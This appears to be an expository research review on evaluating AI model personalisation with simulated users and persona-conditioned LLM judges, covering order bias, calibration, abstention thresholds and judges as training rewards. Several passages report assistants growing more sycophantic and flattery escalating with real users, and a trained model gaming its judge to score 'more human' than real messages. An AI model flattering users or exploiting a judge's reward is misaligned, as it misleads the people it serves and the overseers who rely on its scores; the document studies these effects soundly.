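The simulation swapped the top two assistants, but this is weak evidence against it because the participants' own rankings did not reliably separate those two either. When participants picked one of the two fine-tuned models in the opening choices, they picked the personalised one 52.7% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 2,600 such choices, assuming they are independent, and the study had about 1,200.

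A developer could simulate 2,600 choices cheaply, but a larger sample reduces only random error. When the real difference is under three percentage points, a small systematic bias can reverse it and make the wrong result statistically significant. In PRISM-X, participants were more likely to favour assistants that behaved like a friend and tried to build a relationship, which the personalised model did most. GPT-4o did not favour this behaviour when judging after its own conversations. This bias works against the personalised model and could reverse a difference that small, although it did not change the order of the assistants in this study.

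Personalisation is also unusually hard to measure with a simulated user. A judge can use general taste alone to detect that one assistant is more informative than another, but when an assistant is better only because it suits a particular person, the judge has to predict that person's preferences. GPT-4o's individual results suggest that it mostly failed to do this.

A judge can also mistake signs of personalisation for personalisation itself. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that several open-weight judges gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions had little effect on the judgements of human annotators and GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them down. Models that used these phrases more often in their own responses also rewarded them more as judges.

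Balepur and colleagues found a similar gap between simulated and real users of MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports tailored to a scientist. Before writing, the tool proposes ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section on a certain topic. Judges that received a synthetic user's profile chose the personalised proposals over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. The five real users in a pilot study liked each kind roughly 60% of the time.

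The researchers then interviewed 21 users, who were satisfied with 73% of the tool's output. The interviews revealed nine common problems that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. To test whether judges could have caught these problems, the researchers gave four models the same context as the user, along with a definition of the problem and six examples. No model predicted satisfaction significantly better than always giving the more common answer. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or a specially trained judge might do better.

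### Order effects and unnatural conversations

Kirk and colleagues shuffled the assistants in every trial, so each position should have won about 25% of the time.

| Position | Participants | GPT-4o, participants' conversations | GPT-4o, new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

After new conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first assistant best more than six times as often as the last. Because the assistants' order was shuffled, this bias favoured no assistant overall, which helps explain how the totals could be right while many individual rankings were wrong.

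GPT-4o's simulated participants also behaved differently from real ones in conversation. They tended to bring up evergreen policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real participants raised abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, UK immigration, or news from after GPT-4o's training. The simulated participants resembled one another much more than real ones did, most of all when discussing emotional wellbeing.

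GPT-5.4 scored the messages that people and GPT-4o had written to the assistants. The table gives averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Quality of the user's messages | Participants | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating phrases from the persona | 1.36 | 3.62 |
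| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The prompt may have caused some of this because it instructed GPT-4o to reflect its assigned traits and preferences while chatting. That instruction makes the model more likely to recite them, though people rarely open a conversation by restating their values.

These differences matter even to a developer who cares only about the assistants, because an assistant adapts to its user. The assistants were more opinionated (by 1.25 points), more specific (0.85) and more sycophantic (0.41) with simulated users than with real participants. When a real participant became more flattering, the assistant tended to be more flattering in its next message, so each encouraged the other. When GPT-4o played the user and became more flattering, the assistant became slightly less so. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a harmful escalation of flattery that occurs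 with real ones.

### Persona-conditioned judges as training rewards

Developers can use a persona-conditioned judge to train an assistant as well as to evaluate it. The assistant writes several responses to a request, the judge scores how well each suits the person, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In November 2026, Zhuang, Han and colleagues used this method in *PRISM*. PRISM is a memory system for AI assistants, unrelated to the PRISM dataset. One of its two memories stores facts and events from the user's life, and the other stores lessons about how to help that user, drawn from earlier requests and feedback. To answer a request, the assistant first looks up the lessons and uses them to decide which facts to retrieve.

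The researchers trained the assistant, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on groups of eight responses to the same request. Its reward had two parts:

R = w_task · R_task + w_persona · R_persona

R_task measures whether the assistant completed the task, and R_persona is the judge's score. The researchers weighted them 2 to 1 after comparing several ratios on KnowMeBench, which was also one of their evaluation benchmarks.

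The judge reads the persona, the question, the assistant's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. It gives 0.5 if the answer is correct and the reasoning fits the persona, 0.3 if the answer is correct but fits the persona less well, and 0 if the answer is wrong or clearly conflicts with the persona. The "persona" score therefore also partly measures correctness.

An example in the judge's prompt describes a user who is under pressure at work and wants more time with their children. The reference answer recommends badminton. An assistant that recommends badminton but discusses only its general benefits gets 0.3. To get 0.5, it has to connect the recommendation to the user's stress or family.

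Training compares each response with the average of its group. If all eight responses recommend badminton, they all get the same task reward, and only the persona score determines which ones training reinforces. The assistant could learn to understand the user's situation better, or just to mention the persona in its reasoning. The judge's criteria do not clearly separate the two, and several of the judges in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* confused them.

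Adding the persona reward raised the average score by 3.16 points on the Mem-PAL benchmark and by 2.42 points on KnowMeBench, compared with training on the task reward alone. Much of this evidence also came from language-model judges. Zhuang and colleagues kept the training judge's prompt separate from the evaluation prompts, but they had adapted it from a prompt released with Mem-PAL, so training and evaluation on Mem-PAL may reward similar things. This concern applies less to the gain on KnowMeBench.

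Zhuang and colleagues compared the judge that scored the benchmarks with human annotators, who assessed 200 examples from each benchmark and agreed with it 95% of the time on Mem-PAL and 92% on KnowMeBench. However, a different judge supplied the training reward. The annotators also worked from the same user context and reference information as the judge, so theirs are third-person judgments. The check therefore gives no evidence that the persona reward matches what the users themselves would prefer.

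The lack of validation is a bigger problem when a judge provides a training reward than when it compares finished systems. In a comparison, the judge's random errors tend to cancel, but training pushes the assistant to do more of whatever the judge overrates. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in training a model to write messages like those of a particular person. A judge compared each message with the real one on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the model's message seemed much more likely to be the human's. In early experiments, the model learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The researchers then capped the reward at a score of 5.

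This kind of exaggeration can also occur when models are trained on real people's choices. In PRISM-X, the two models trained this way became more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, both of which participants rewarded. A simulated user adds its own biases to the human ones.

### Newer simulators

Kirk and colleagues caution that they tested a common but fairly naive method, GPT-4o with a plain written profile, so their results don't show the best that a simulator could do. Later models may follow a persona better or depend less on the order of the transcripts. The researchers released the simulated data alongside the matching human data so that others can run newer simulators on the same trials.

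In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to work out a person's likely stance, emotions and goals before writing a reply in their name. In a live test, 111 participants replied to a Reddit post and then compared their reply with three simulated ones. About 56% rated HumanLM's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative. The test is unusually direct because participants judged the simulated replies against their own. But someone's stance on a Reddit post is often easy to guess, and on the researchers' own benchmark of real users' replies, HumanLM's average alignment score was only 13.2%.

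Wang and colleagues tested their simulator on 128 PRISM participants whose data they had kept out of training. Human annotators read a participant's earlier messages and then judged which of two possible next messages was real. They chose the simulated one 57% of the time. The researchers found that GPT-5, though much larger, still sounded like an assistant. *MIMESIS*, published in October 2026, also used 128 PRISM participants and compared simulated and real messages on qualities such as communication style and reactions to errors. Its 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.1, about level with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 79.7.

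Such simulators could make test conversations more realistic, addressing one of the weaknesses in PRISM-X. They don't yet solve the problem of predicting preferences, because none of these tests measured which assistant the person liked best. A simulator could reproduce someone's spelling, bluntness and favourite subjects and still pick the wrong assistant for them.

Richer personas may also improve predictions, but survey evidence is mixed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that simulations based on interviews reached 83% of people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, compared with 74% for simulations based on demographics. By contrast, accuracy in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) was 0.748 with extensive personal data and 0.746 with demographics alone, while random answers scored 0.629.

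PersonaJudge, published two months after PRISM-X, is closer to the task because it predicts real annotators' preferences. On average, however, it did not reliably beat a baseline that always predicts an annotator's most frequent verdict. He and colleagues warn against treating PersonaJudge as a replacement for human evaluators, since it handles uncertain and borderline cases poorly and could bias decisions that depend on them.

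## When the judge should abstain

In selective judging, a persona-conditioned judge abstains whenever its certainty score falls below a threshold. This can considerably raise accuracy on the pairs it does judge. In the main test on chatbot responses, however, the judge probably didn't need a persona for many of those pairs.

Two figures describe the result. **Coverage** is the share of items on which the judge gives a verdict, and **selective accuracy** is the share of those verdicts that are right. Neither means much alone, because a judge could reach 100% accuracy by answering a single easy question. If the judge covers a share c of the items, its accuracy without abstaining is

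A = c·a_high + (1 − c)·a_low

where a_high is accuracy above the threshold and a_low is accuracy below it. Suppose a judge is right on 720 of 1,000 pairs. It keeps 200 verdicts, of which 180 are right, so selective accuracy is 90%. The 800 discarded verdicts then include 540 correct ones and 260 wrong ones. The judge itself is no better than before, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

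The easiest confidence score to obtain is verbal certainty, a number the judge writes with its verdict. Researchers can instead run the judge several times and measure how often it gives the same answer, or use the model's internal probabilities if they have access to them.

### Abstentions and ties

Unlike a tie verdict, an abstention makes no prediction about the person, so it affects coverage but not selective accuracy. Dong and colleagues also point out that the experimenter can change the threshold on a certainty score afterwards, whereas a tie option fixes how the items are sorted.

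Judges also seem reluctant to declare ties. Dong and colleagues report that their models rarely did so, but they give no count, and their result on PRISM is hard to reconcile with this. About 20% of the pairs in that test were ties, so a judge that never declared a tie could be right at most 80% of the time. GPT-4 scored 72.7%. If it had declared no ties, it would have needed about 91% accuracy on the remaining pairs, compared with the 72.8% it reached when the test contained no ties. Either GPT-4 recognised many of the PRISM ties or the scoring differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

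In the PersonaJudge experiment, when the models were not given examples of a person's past verdicts, they almost never answered "neutral", although the annotators often did. An experimenter therefore cannot rely on a tie option to show where a judge is unsure.

### Accuracy above a threshold of 80

Dong and colleagues asked their judges for a certainty score from 1 to 100 and defined the scale by the evidence in the persona. A score of up to 20 meant the persona contained little or no evidence about the choice, and a score above 80 meant it contained "direct and explicit evidence". They set a threshold of 80 by hand for every model.

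| Judge and dataset | Coverage | Right above the threshold | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PRISM | 12% | 108 of 120 (90%) | 612 of 871 (70%) |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 16% | 385 of 480 (80%) | 1,526 of 2,535 (60%) |
| GPT-4, Empathetic Conversations | 1% | 4 of 4 | 295 of 502 (59%) |
| Command R+, PRISM | 15% | 133 of 149 (89%) | 587 of 852 (69%) |
| Command R+, OpinionQA | 0.1% | 2 of 2 | 1,856 of 3,013 (62%) |
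| Llama 3 70B, PRISM | 76% | 570 of 758 (75%) | 150 of 240 (63%) |
| Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | 45% | 964 of 1,366 (71%) | 928 of 1,640 (57%) |
| GPT-3.5, PRISM | 77% | 520 of 773 (67%) | 135 of 227 (59%) |
| GPT-3.5, OpinionQA | 97% | 1,641 of 2,890 (57%) | 58 of 102 (57%) |

GPT-4's confident verdicts were about 20 percentage points more accurate than its other verdicts on both PRISM and OpinionQA. Dong and colleagues conclude that confident verdicts reach accuracy above 80%, the level Zheng and colleagues had reported for ordinary judges.

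For OpinionQA, the data do not establish this. The 95% interval for 385 correct verdicts out of 480 is

0.802 ± 1.96 × √(0.802 × 0.198 / 480) = 0.802 ± 0.036

or about 77% to 84%. A true accuracy of 78% would fit the result as well as one of 82%. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the formula treats the 480 items as independent although they come from only 15 survey questions. The PRISM result does clear the mark, with an interval of roughly 83% to 94%, but it covers only about one pair in eight.

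GPT-3.5's confidence scores were almost useless. It gave high scores to nearly every OpinionQA item and was no more accurate on those than on the rest. Llama 3's scores contained some information, since its high-confidence OpinionQA verdicts were right 14 points more often than its other verdicts. But its scores fell within a narrow range, so a threshold of 80 dropped far fewer of its verdicts than of GPT-4's. The same score evidently means different things for different models, so using a single threshold is slightly unfair to Llama 3. Comparing the models at equal coverage would be more informative.

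Dong and colleagues also suggest that the share of confident verdicts indicates how hard a task is for a given persona. GPT-4 was confident on 46% of Personal Reddit items, where the text often reveals a lot about the writer, and on only 1% of Empathetic Conversations, where the personas provided little information about the essays. This is a sensible use for the scores, but they were less useful for identifying correct verdicts within a dataset. On Personal Reddit, GPT-4's confident verdicts were right 94% of the time and the others 95%.

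### What a high score detects

If a high score means that the persona contains decisive evidence, most high scores should disappear when most of the persona is removed. Dong and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 either three attributes they considered important (education, location and ethnicity) or only the person's religion, which they considered less important.

| Persona | OpinionQA, confident items | OpinionQA, all items | PRISM, confident pairs | PRISM, all pairs |
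|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 480 (80% right) | 63% right | 120 (90% right) | 73% right |
| Three attributes | 239 (83% right) | 61% right | 115 (90% right) | 71% right |
| Religion only | 10 (40% right) | 59% right | 92 (88% right) | 73% right |

On OpinionQA, the confidence scores worked as intended. When the persona contained only religion, the number of items on which GPT-4 was confident fell from 480 to 10. On PRISM, with the same restriction, GPT-4 was still confident on 92 pairs and was right on 88% of them. Some PRISM conversations concern religion, but a person's religion can hardly provide direct and explicit evidence about that many chatbot responses. Dong and colleagues attribute this result to one response often being so much better that the choice was obvious whatever the persona contained. GPT-4 seems to have scored how obvious the answer was, although it was instructed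 to score the evidence in the profile.

Command R+ followed the instructions even less closely. On PRISM, it gave confident verdicts on 149 pairs with the full profile, 305 with three attributes and 214 with religion alone. These verdicts were 89% accurate with the full profile, 74% with three attributes and 78% with religion alone.

The last column of the table shows that GPT-4's overall accuracy was the same with religion alone as with all nine attributes in the PRISM profiles. Each figure has a margin of error of almost three points, so the other attributes may have helped slightly. But one loosely relevant attribute produced all of GPT-4's 4.3-point advantage over a prompt without a persona, so that advantage now looks less like the result of knowing the person.

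A persona could help a judge with pairs on which people differ, but these are also the pairs on which a cautious judge abstains. Suppose one response to the retired man's question about his shopping street is clear and the other breaks off in mid-sentence. A judge can be certain that he prefers the first without knowing anything about him. If the choice is between a neutral summary and a call to petition the council, the answer depends on him, and a cautious judge abstains. On PRISM, abstention may therefore drop the pairs that depend on the person and keep those that almost anyone would decide alike.

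PRISM offers no direct test of this, because hardly any of its pairs have verdicts from several people. Better evidence comes from judges without personas. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) collected three to five human verdicts on each of a set of Chatbot Arena pairs. On pairs that its judges decided, an average of 90.2% of the annotators sided with the majority, compared with 81.5% on pairs where the judges abstained. Abstaining more often where people disagree is right for a judge that stands in for the average rater, and the paper presents it as a strength. But a persona-conditioned judge that does the same avoids the cases its persona was meant to help with.

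*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that low average error in predicting individuals' answers to personality questionnaires is not in itself evidence that the predictions are individualised.

A fairer test would repeat the comparisons used for ordinary accuracy, but only on the confident verdicts. If a judge is right on 90% of its confident pairs with the correct persona and on 89% with a stranger's, the confidence threshold simply selects easy pairs. Dong and colleagues did not swap personas, but their religion-only condition is close to a swap, and on PRISM it changed selective accuracy by only two points.

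### Comparison with human readers

Dong and colleagues also gave the same task to 30 US annotators, who read OpinionQA profiles, guessed how each person had answered, and rated their own certainty. Each of 300 items received three guesses, and the majority guess counted as the human verdict.

| Accuracy on 300 OpinionQA items | All items | Own high-certainty items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 79.2% (38 of 48) |
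| Majority of three annotators | 63.3% | 71.4% (30 of 42) |
| Single annotators | 59.6% | 64.4% (94 of 146) |

Overall, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the majority vote of three annotators. Dong and colleagues write that it surpassed them on high-certainty items, but the samples are too small to show this, because the difference is about eight points and the margin of error is about 18. GPT-4 and the annotators were also confident about different items, so the ones GPT-4 was confident about might have been easier.

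The annotators struggled as well. Two of them gave the same answer to an item only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Dong and colleagues call this reasonably high consistency, which seems generous. The low agreement fits their broader argument that a stranger's guess is a poor substitute for asking the person. Handing uncertain items to a hired annotator would also gain little, since GPT-4 was right on 59% of the items where its certainty was low, and the annotators' majority was right on 62% of the items where they were unsure themselves.

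### How informative are certainty scores?

A judge's certainty score is badly calibrated if verdicts with a score of 90 are right much less than 90% of the time. It discriminates badly if correct verdicts do not get higher scores than wrong ones. Abstention depends mainly on discrimination. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its score is always 60, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

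The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. Dong and colleagues chose verbal certainty partly because earlier research had found it more reliable than a model's internal probabilities. Jung and colleagues later found the opposite for preference judgments by ordinary judges. On two datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's verbal certainty had an AUROC of about 0.55, compared with 0.64 and 0.73 for its internal probabilities.

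*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open models from 2024 on three sets of human preferences. The certainty that the models stated in numbers was useless for deciding when to abstain, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve combinations, no better than chance. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the model's two probabilities for the same response worked much better, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.82. If a model gives response A a 95% chance when it comes first and a 25% chance when it comes second, the average is 60%, so the judge is less certain than either order alone suggests. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

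Newer models still seem to answer when they should abstain. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was asked to pick the legal holding that fitted a case or abstain. When no option was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Counting answers with a stated confidence below 90% as abstentions removed many of these errors, but the researchers needed labelled data to find that threshold. This was a legal task, so models could do better or worse when predicting preferences.

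#### Several simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues obtained better confidence scores by simulating several annotators. They put five examples of human verdicts in the prompt, repeated this with five different sets of examples, and averaged the model's probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this method raised GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

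Most of the gain came from asking the model several times with varied prompts, and very little came from information about individual annotators. The AUROC was 0.723 when each set of examples carried one annotator's verdicts, 0.718 when the examples carried the majority's verdicts, and 0.705 when they carried random verdicts.

#### Tests with information about the person

Only a few researchers have tested the certainty of judges that receive personal data. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to imitate 88 crowd workers. The model received each worker's answers to 25 demographic questions and three surveys, then predicted their answers to 43 further questions on a seven-point scale. The system filled in the model's answer when the model gave it a probability above 75%, and otherwise asked the worker.

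The system answered 51% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points, compared with 1.22 over all questions. That implies an error of about 1.48 on the questions it passed to the workers, so the probabilities were clearly informative. The workers also answered the automated questions themselves before seeing the predictions, so their answers are good first-person labels. However, the researchers chose the threshold to balance accuracy and coverage, so the result may slightly overstate how well the system works. They also didn't compare the system with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. If nearly everyone strongly agrees with a statement, a model can be confident and correct without using anyone's earlier answers.

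Lee and colleagues tested calibration in VRF, their trained reward model. VRF shrinks a response's predicted lead when the dimensions of taste that it scores disagree:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) )

Here σ converts a lead into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. μ is the average lead of response A under the person's weights, and s² is the variance of the lead across the dimensions. If μ is 2 and the dimensions agree completely, the probability that the person prefers A is 88%. If s² is 4, it falls to 78%. The correction can make the prediction less certain, but it never changes which response is predicted to win.

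On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 2.7 points for VRF and 8.4 for a pooled model. A small gap alone would not make the probabilities useful for deciding when to abstain, because a model that gave every verdict a 62% probability would also achieve it. VRF's probabilities do seem to help separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.224, compared with 0.236 for a model with the same accuracy that gave every verdict the same probability. The pooled model scored 0.240, which was no better than a constant probability would score at its accuracy.

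The improvement is modest, and on Reddit summaries with 150 training pairs per person, VRF was slightly worse calibrated than the pooled model. Lee and colleagues did not test abstention or compare VRF's calibration with that of other personalised models, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from personal information.

### Thresholds with an error guarantee

A confidence threshold chosen by hand doesn't guarantee a future error rate. On Chatbot Arena, Jung and colleagues treated GPT-4 Turbo's confidence as its probability of agreeing with people and accepted every verdict above 85%. Agreement reached 85% in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they instead chose the lowest threshold that had reached 85% on a labelled sample, agreement reached the target about half the time, because an estimate from a sample is about as likely to be too high as too low.

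Jung and colleagues' own procedure builds in a safety margin:

1. The researcher collects about 500 pairs with known human preferences and records the judge's verdict and certainty for each.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, the researcher counts the wrong verdicts among those the judge would give.
3. From this count, the researcher calculates an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. The researcher lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the permitted error rate.

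The bound is the highest error rate at which the judge would still be reasonably likely to make as few errors as it did. If a judge makes no errors in n verdicts, the bound R at 95% confidence solves (1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05. A judge needs 29 correct verdicts in a row to establish an error rate below 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

When the target was 85% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena, this procedure judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of the splits, as designed. GPT-4 Turbo, judging every pair, agreed with people on about 78%. The procedure also saved money by using a cheap model first and a more expensive one only when the cheap model's certainty was too low.

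*SCOPE* uses a less strict rule. For a permitted error rate α, each wrong verdict in the labelled sample adds 1 − α to a running total and each correct verdict subtracts α. A threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. This rule keeps the error rate at or below α on average over the samples a researcher might have drawn, whereas Jung and colleagues' procedure keeps it there for at least 90% of those samples. With α at 10%, the judges in *SCOPE* covered 43% to 58% of Chatbot Arena pairs.

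If the permitted error rate is 20%, GPT-4's confident verdicts on OpinionQA pass the looser rule but fail the stricter one. The 95 wrong verdicts add 76 and the 385 correct ones subtract 77, so the total is −1 and the threshold passes the looser rule. It fails the stricter rule because the upper bound on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 23%. The 120 confident PRISM verdicts would pass both. A developer who needs firm assurance of 80% accuracy on items like OpinionQA's would have to raise the threshold and accept even less coverage, or label more items.

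#### More evidence before abstaining

An uncertain judge can look for more information before abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. If a judge was uncertain, the program searched the web, added the results to the prompt and asked again. The judge abstained only if it was still uncertain. The researchers set both uncertainty thresholds with the same kind of upper bound.

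On one set of questions, with a permitted error rate of 20%, the second attempt raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's coverage from 7% to 82%. But the search results made the judges less certain on 14% to 29% of items. The formal guarantee covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main experiment tried many pairs and chose the one with the highest coverage. The error rates still stayed within the limit, and the researchers also provide a more conservative version that corrects for this selection.

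A persona-conditioned judge could similarly retrieve more of the person's history. This might help less than searching the web does for factual questions, because the web usually contains the answer, while the person's earlier conversations may contain nothing about the choice at hand.

#### Averages over people

These guarantees all concern ordinary judges, and they hold on average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an average guarantee can hide large differences between easy and hard prompts, and that an exact guarantee for every case is impossible without strong assumptions. An average can also hide differences between users. Suppose 80% of a judge's verdicts concern users with common tastes, for whom it is wrong 5% of the time, and 20% concern users with unusual tastes, for whom it is wrong 30% of the time.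 The overall error rate is 10%, so a guarantee of 90% accuracy holds even though the judge is right only 70% of the time for users with unusual tastes.

Setting a threshold for each person would solve this in principle, but it takes too much data. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, it takes 29 accepted verdicts to establish 90% accuracy. If the judge is confident on 12% of pairs, as GPT-4 was on PRISM, getting 29 accepted verdicts takes about 240 labelled pairs. The median PRISM participant in PersonalRewardBench has 22. Thresholds for groups of similar users are more realistic, although people within a group still differ.

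The guarantees also assume that the labelled pairs resemble the pairs the judge will later evaluate. Jung and colleagues found that theirs still held when the responses came from different chatbots. They might be less likely to hold for different users, because people who supply hundreds of labels are unlikely to be typical.

### What to do after an abstention

The obvious alternative to guessing is to ask the person, which gives the judge a first-person label but uses up the person's patience. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studied web agents that can ask about preferences they may need in later tasks. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions, and its net benefit fell once they subtracted a penalty for the extra ones. In Chan and colleagues' study, workers still had to answer about half of the survey. For the rest, 42%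 preferred to monitor the system's decisions, and only 6% trusted it fully.

If a wrong verdict does as much harm as asking the person four questions, the judge should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds one in four. This rule requires well-calibrated confidence scores, so the certainty a judge expresses in words is a poor basis for it.

What a judge should ask depends on why it is uncertain. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that act without waiting for a request, distinguishes several cases. If the assistant knows little about someone, it can ask about a general preference. If it knows the general preference but the situation is ambiguous, it should ask about the situation. In a third case, the person has no single stable preference, so more questions will not help. An abstaining judge would need to report which case applies, and it cannot do that with a single score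 from 1 to 100.

A second option is to **collect more history** before judging again. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes an efficient way to do this, tested on PRISM. The method keeps a range of plausible weights for a new user's tastes. In each round, it shows the user the pair of responses whose predicted outcome varies most across that range. For example, if the user might like either brevity or detail, a short response paired with a long one is more informative than two short ones. The user's choices help with later verdicts as well as the current one.

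A developer who cannot reach the person can use a pooled judge, which predicts general taste. It gives a verdict on every pair and is often a good guess, since trained pooled models have been hard to beat on PRISM. It is also the option most likely to be wrong about someone with unusual tastes, so the developer should record its verdicts separately from the personal ones. Passing the pair to a stronger model, as Jung and colleagues did, helps if the first judge missed something, but not if the persona contains nothing relevant, because the stronger model receives the same persona.

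With more than two responses, a judge can also partly abstain. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge returns a shortlist that contains the person's favourite with high probability, and picks a single response only when it can certify the choice. Narrowing four chatbots to two would at least give a human participant fewer to compare.

### The case for and against

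Abstention makes most sense when a wrong verdict causes lasting harm and there is some way to replace it. For example, if a developer uses a judge's guesses about a user's preferences as training data, the resulting system learns stereotypes as though they were that user's choices, so a missing label is less harmful than a false one. Developers can also use abstentions to decide where to spend a limited budget for human labels. In OpinionQA, GPT-4's certainty fell sharply when the persona had less detail, so the scores marked the cases in which the persona was too sparse, much as Dong and colleagues had hoped.

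Abstention is hardest to justify when researchers use the judge to compare chatbots. Dong and colleagues advise them to prioritize high-certainty verdicts, but those verdicts may not be representative. Suppose users choose between chatbots X and Y in 1,000 conversations. In 200, one response is obviously better, and X wins 70% of the time. In the other 800, the choice is a matter of taste, and Y wins 55% of the time. Each chatbot wins 500 times overall. A judge that abstains on those 800 and is always right about the other 200 would pick X in 70% of its verdicts.

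This bias would be especially damaging in a test of personalisation. If X writes better in general and Y adapts better to each user, dropping the uncertain pairs removes most of the evidence in Y's favour. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), calibrated certainty should flag likely errors in tasks with a correct answer, but preserve legitimate differences of opinion in preference tasks. A researcher can preserve these differences by keeping every pair and counting an uncertain one as, say, 55% for X and 45% for Y, provided the probabilities are well calibrated.

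Abstention can exclude people as well as pairs. If a judge is uncertain mainly about users who have unusual tastes or often answer "neutral", a high confidence threshold removes them from the evaluation while selective accuracy rises. An overall coverage of 50% could mean that the judge decides half of each user's pairs, or all pairs for half of the users and none for the rest. Reporting coverage for each person alongside the overall figure would show the difference.
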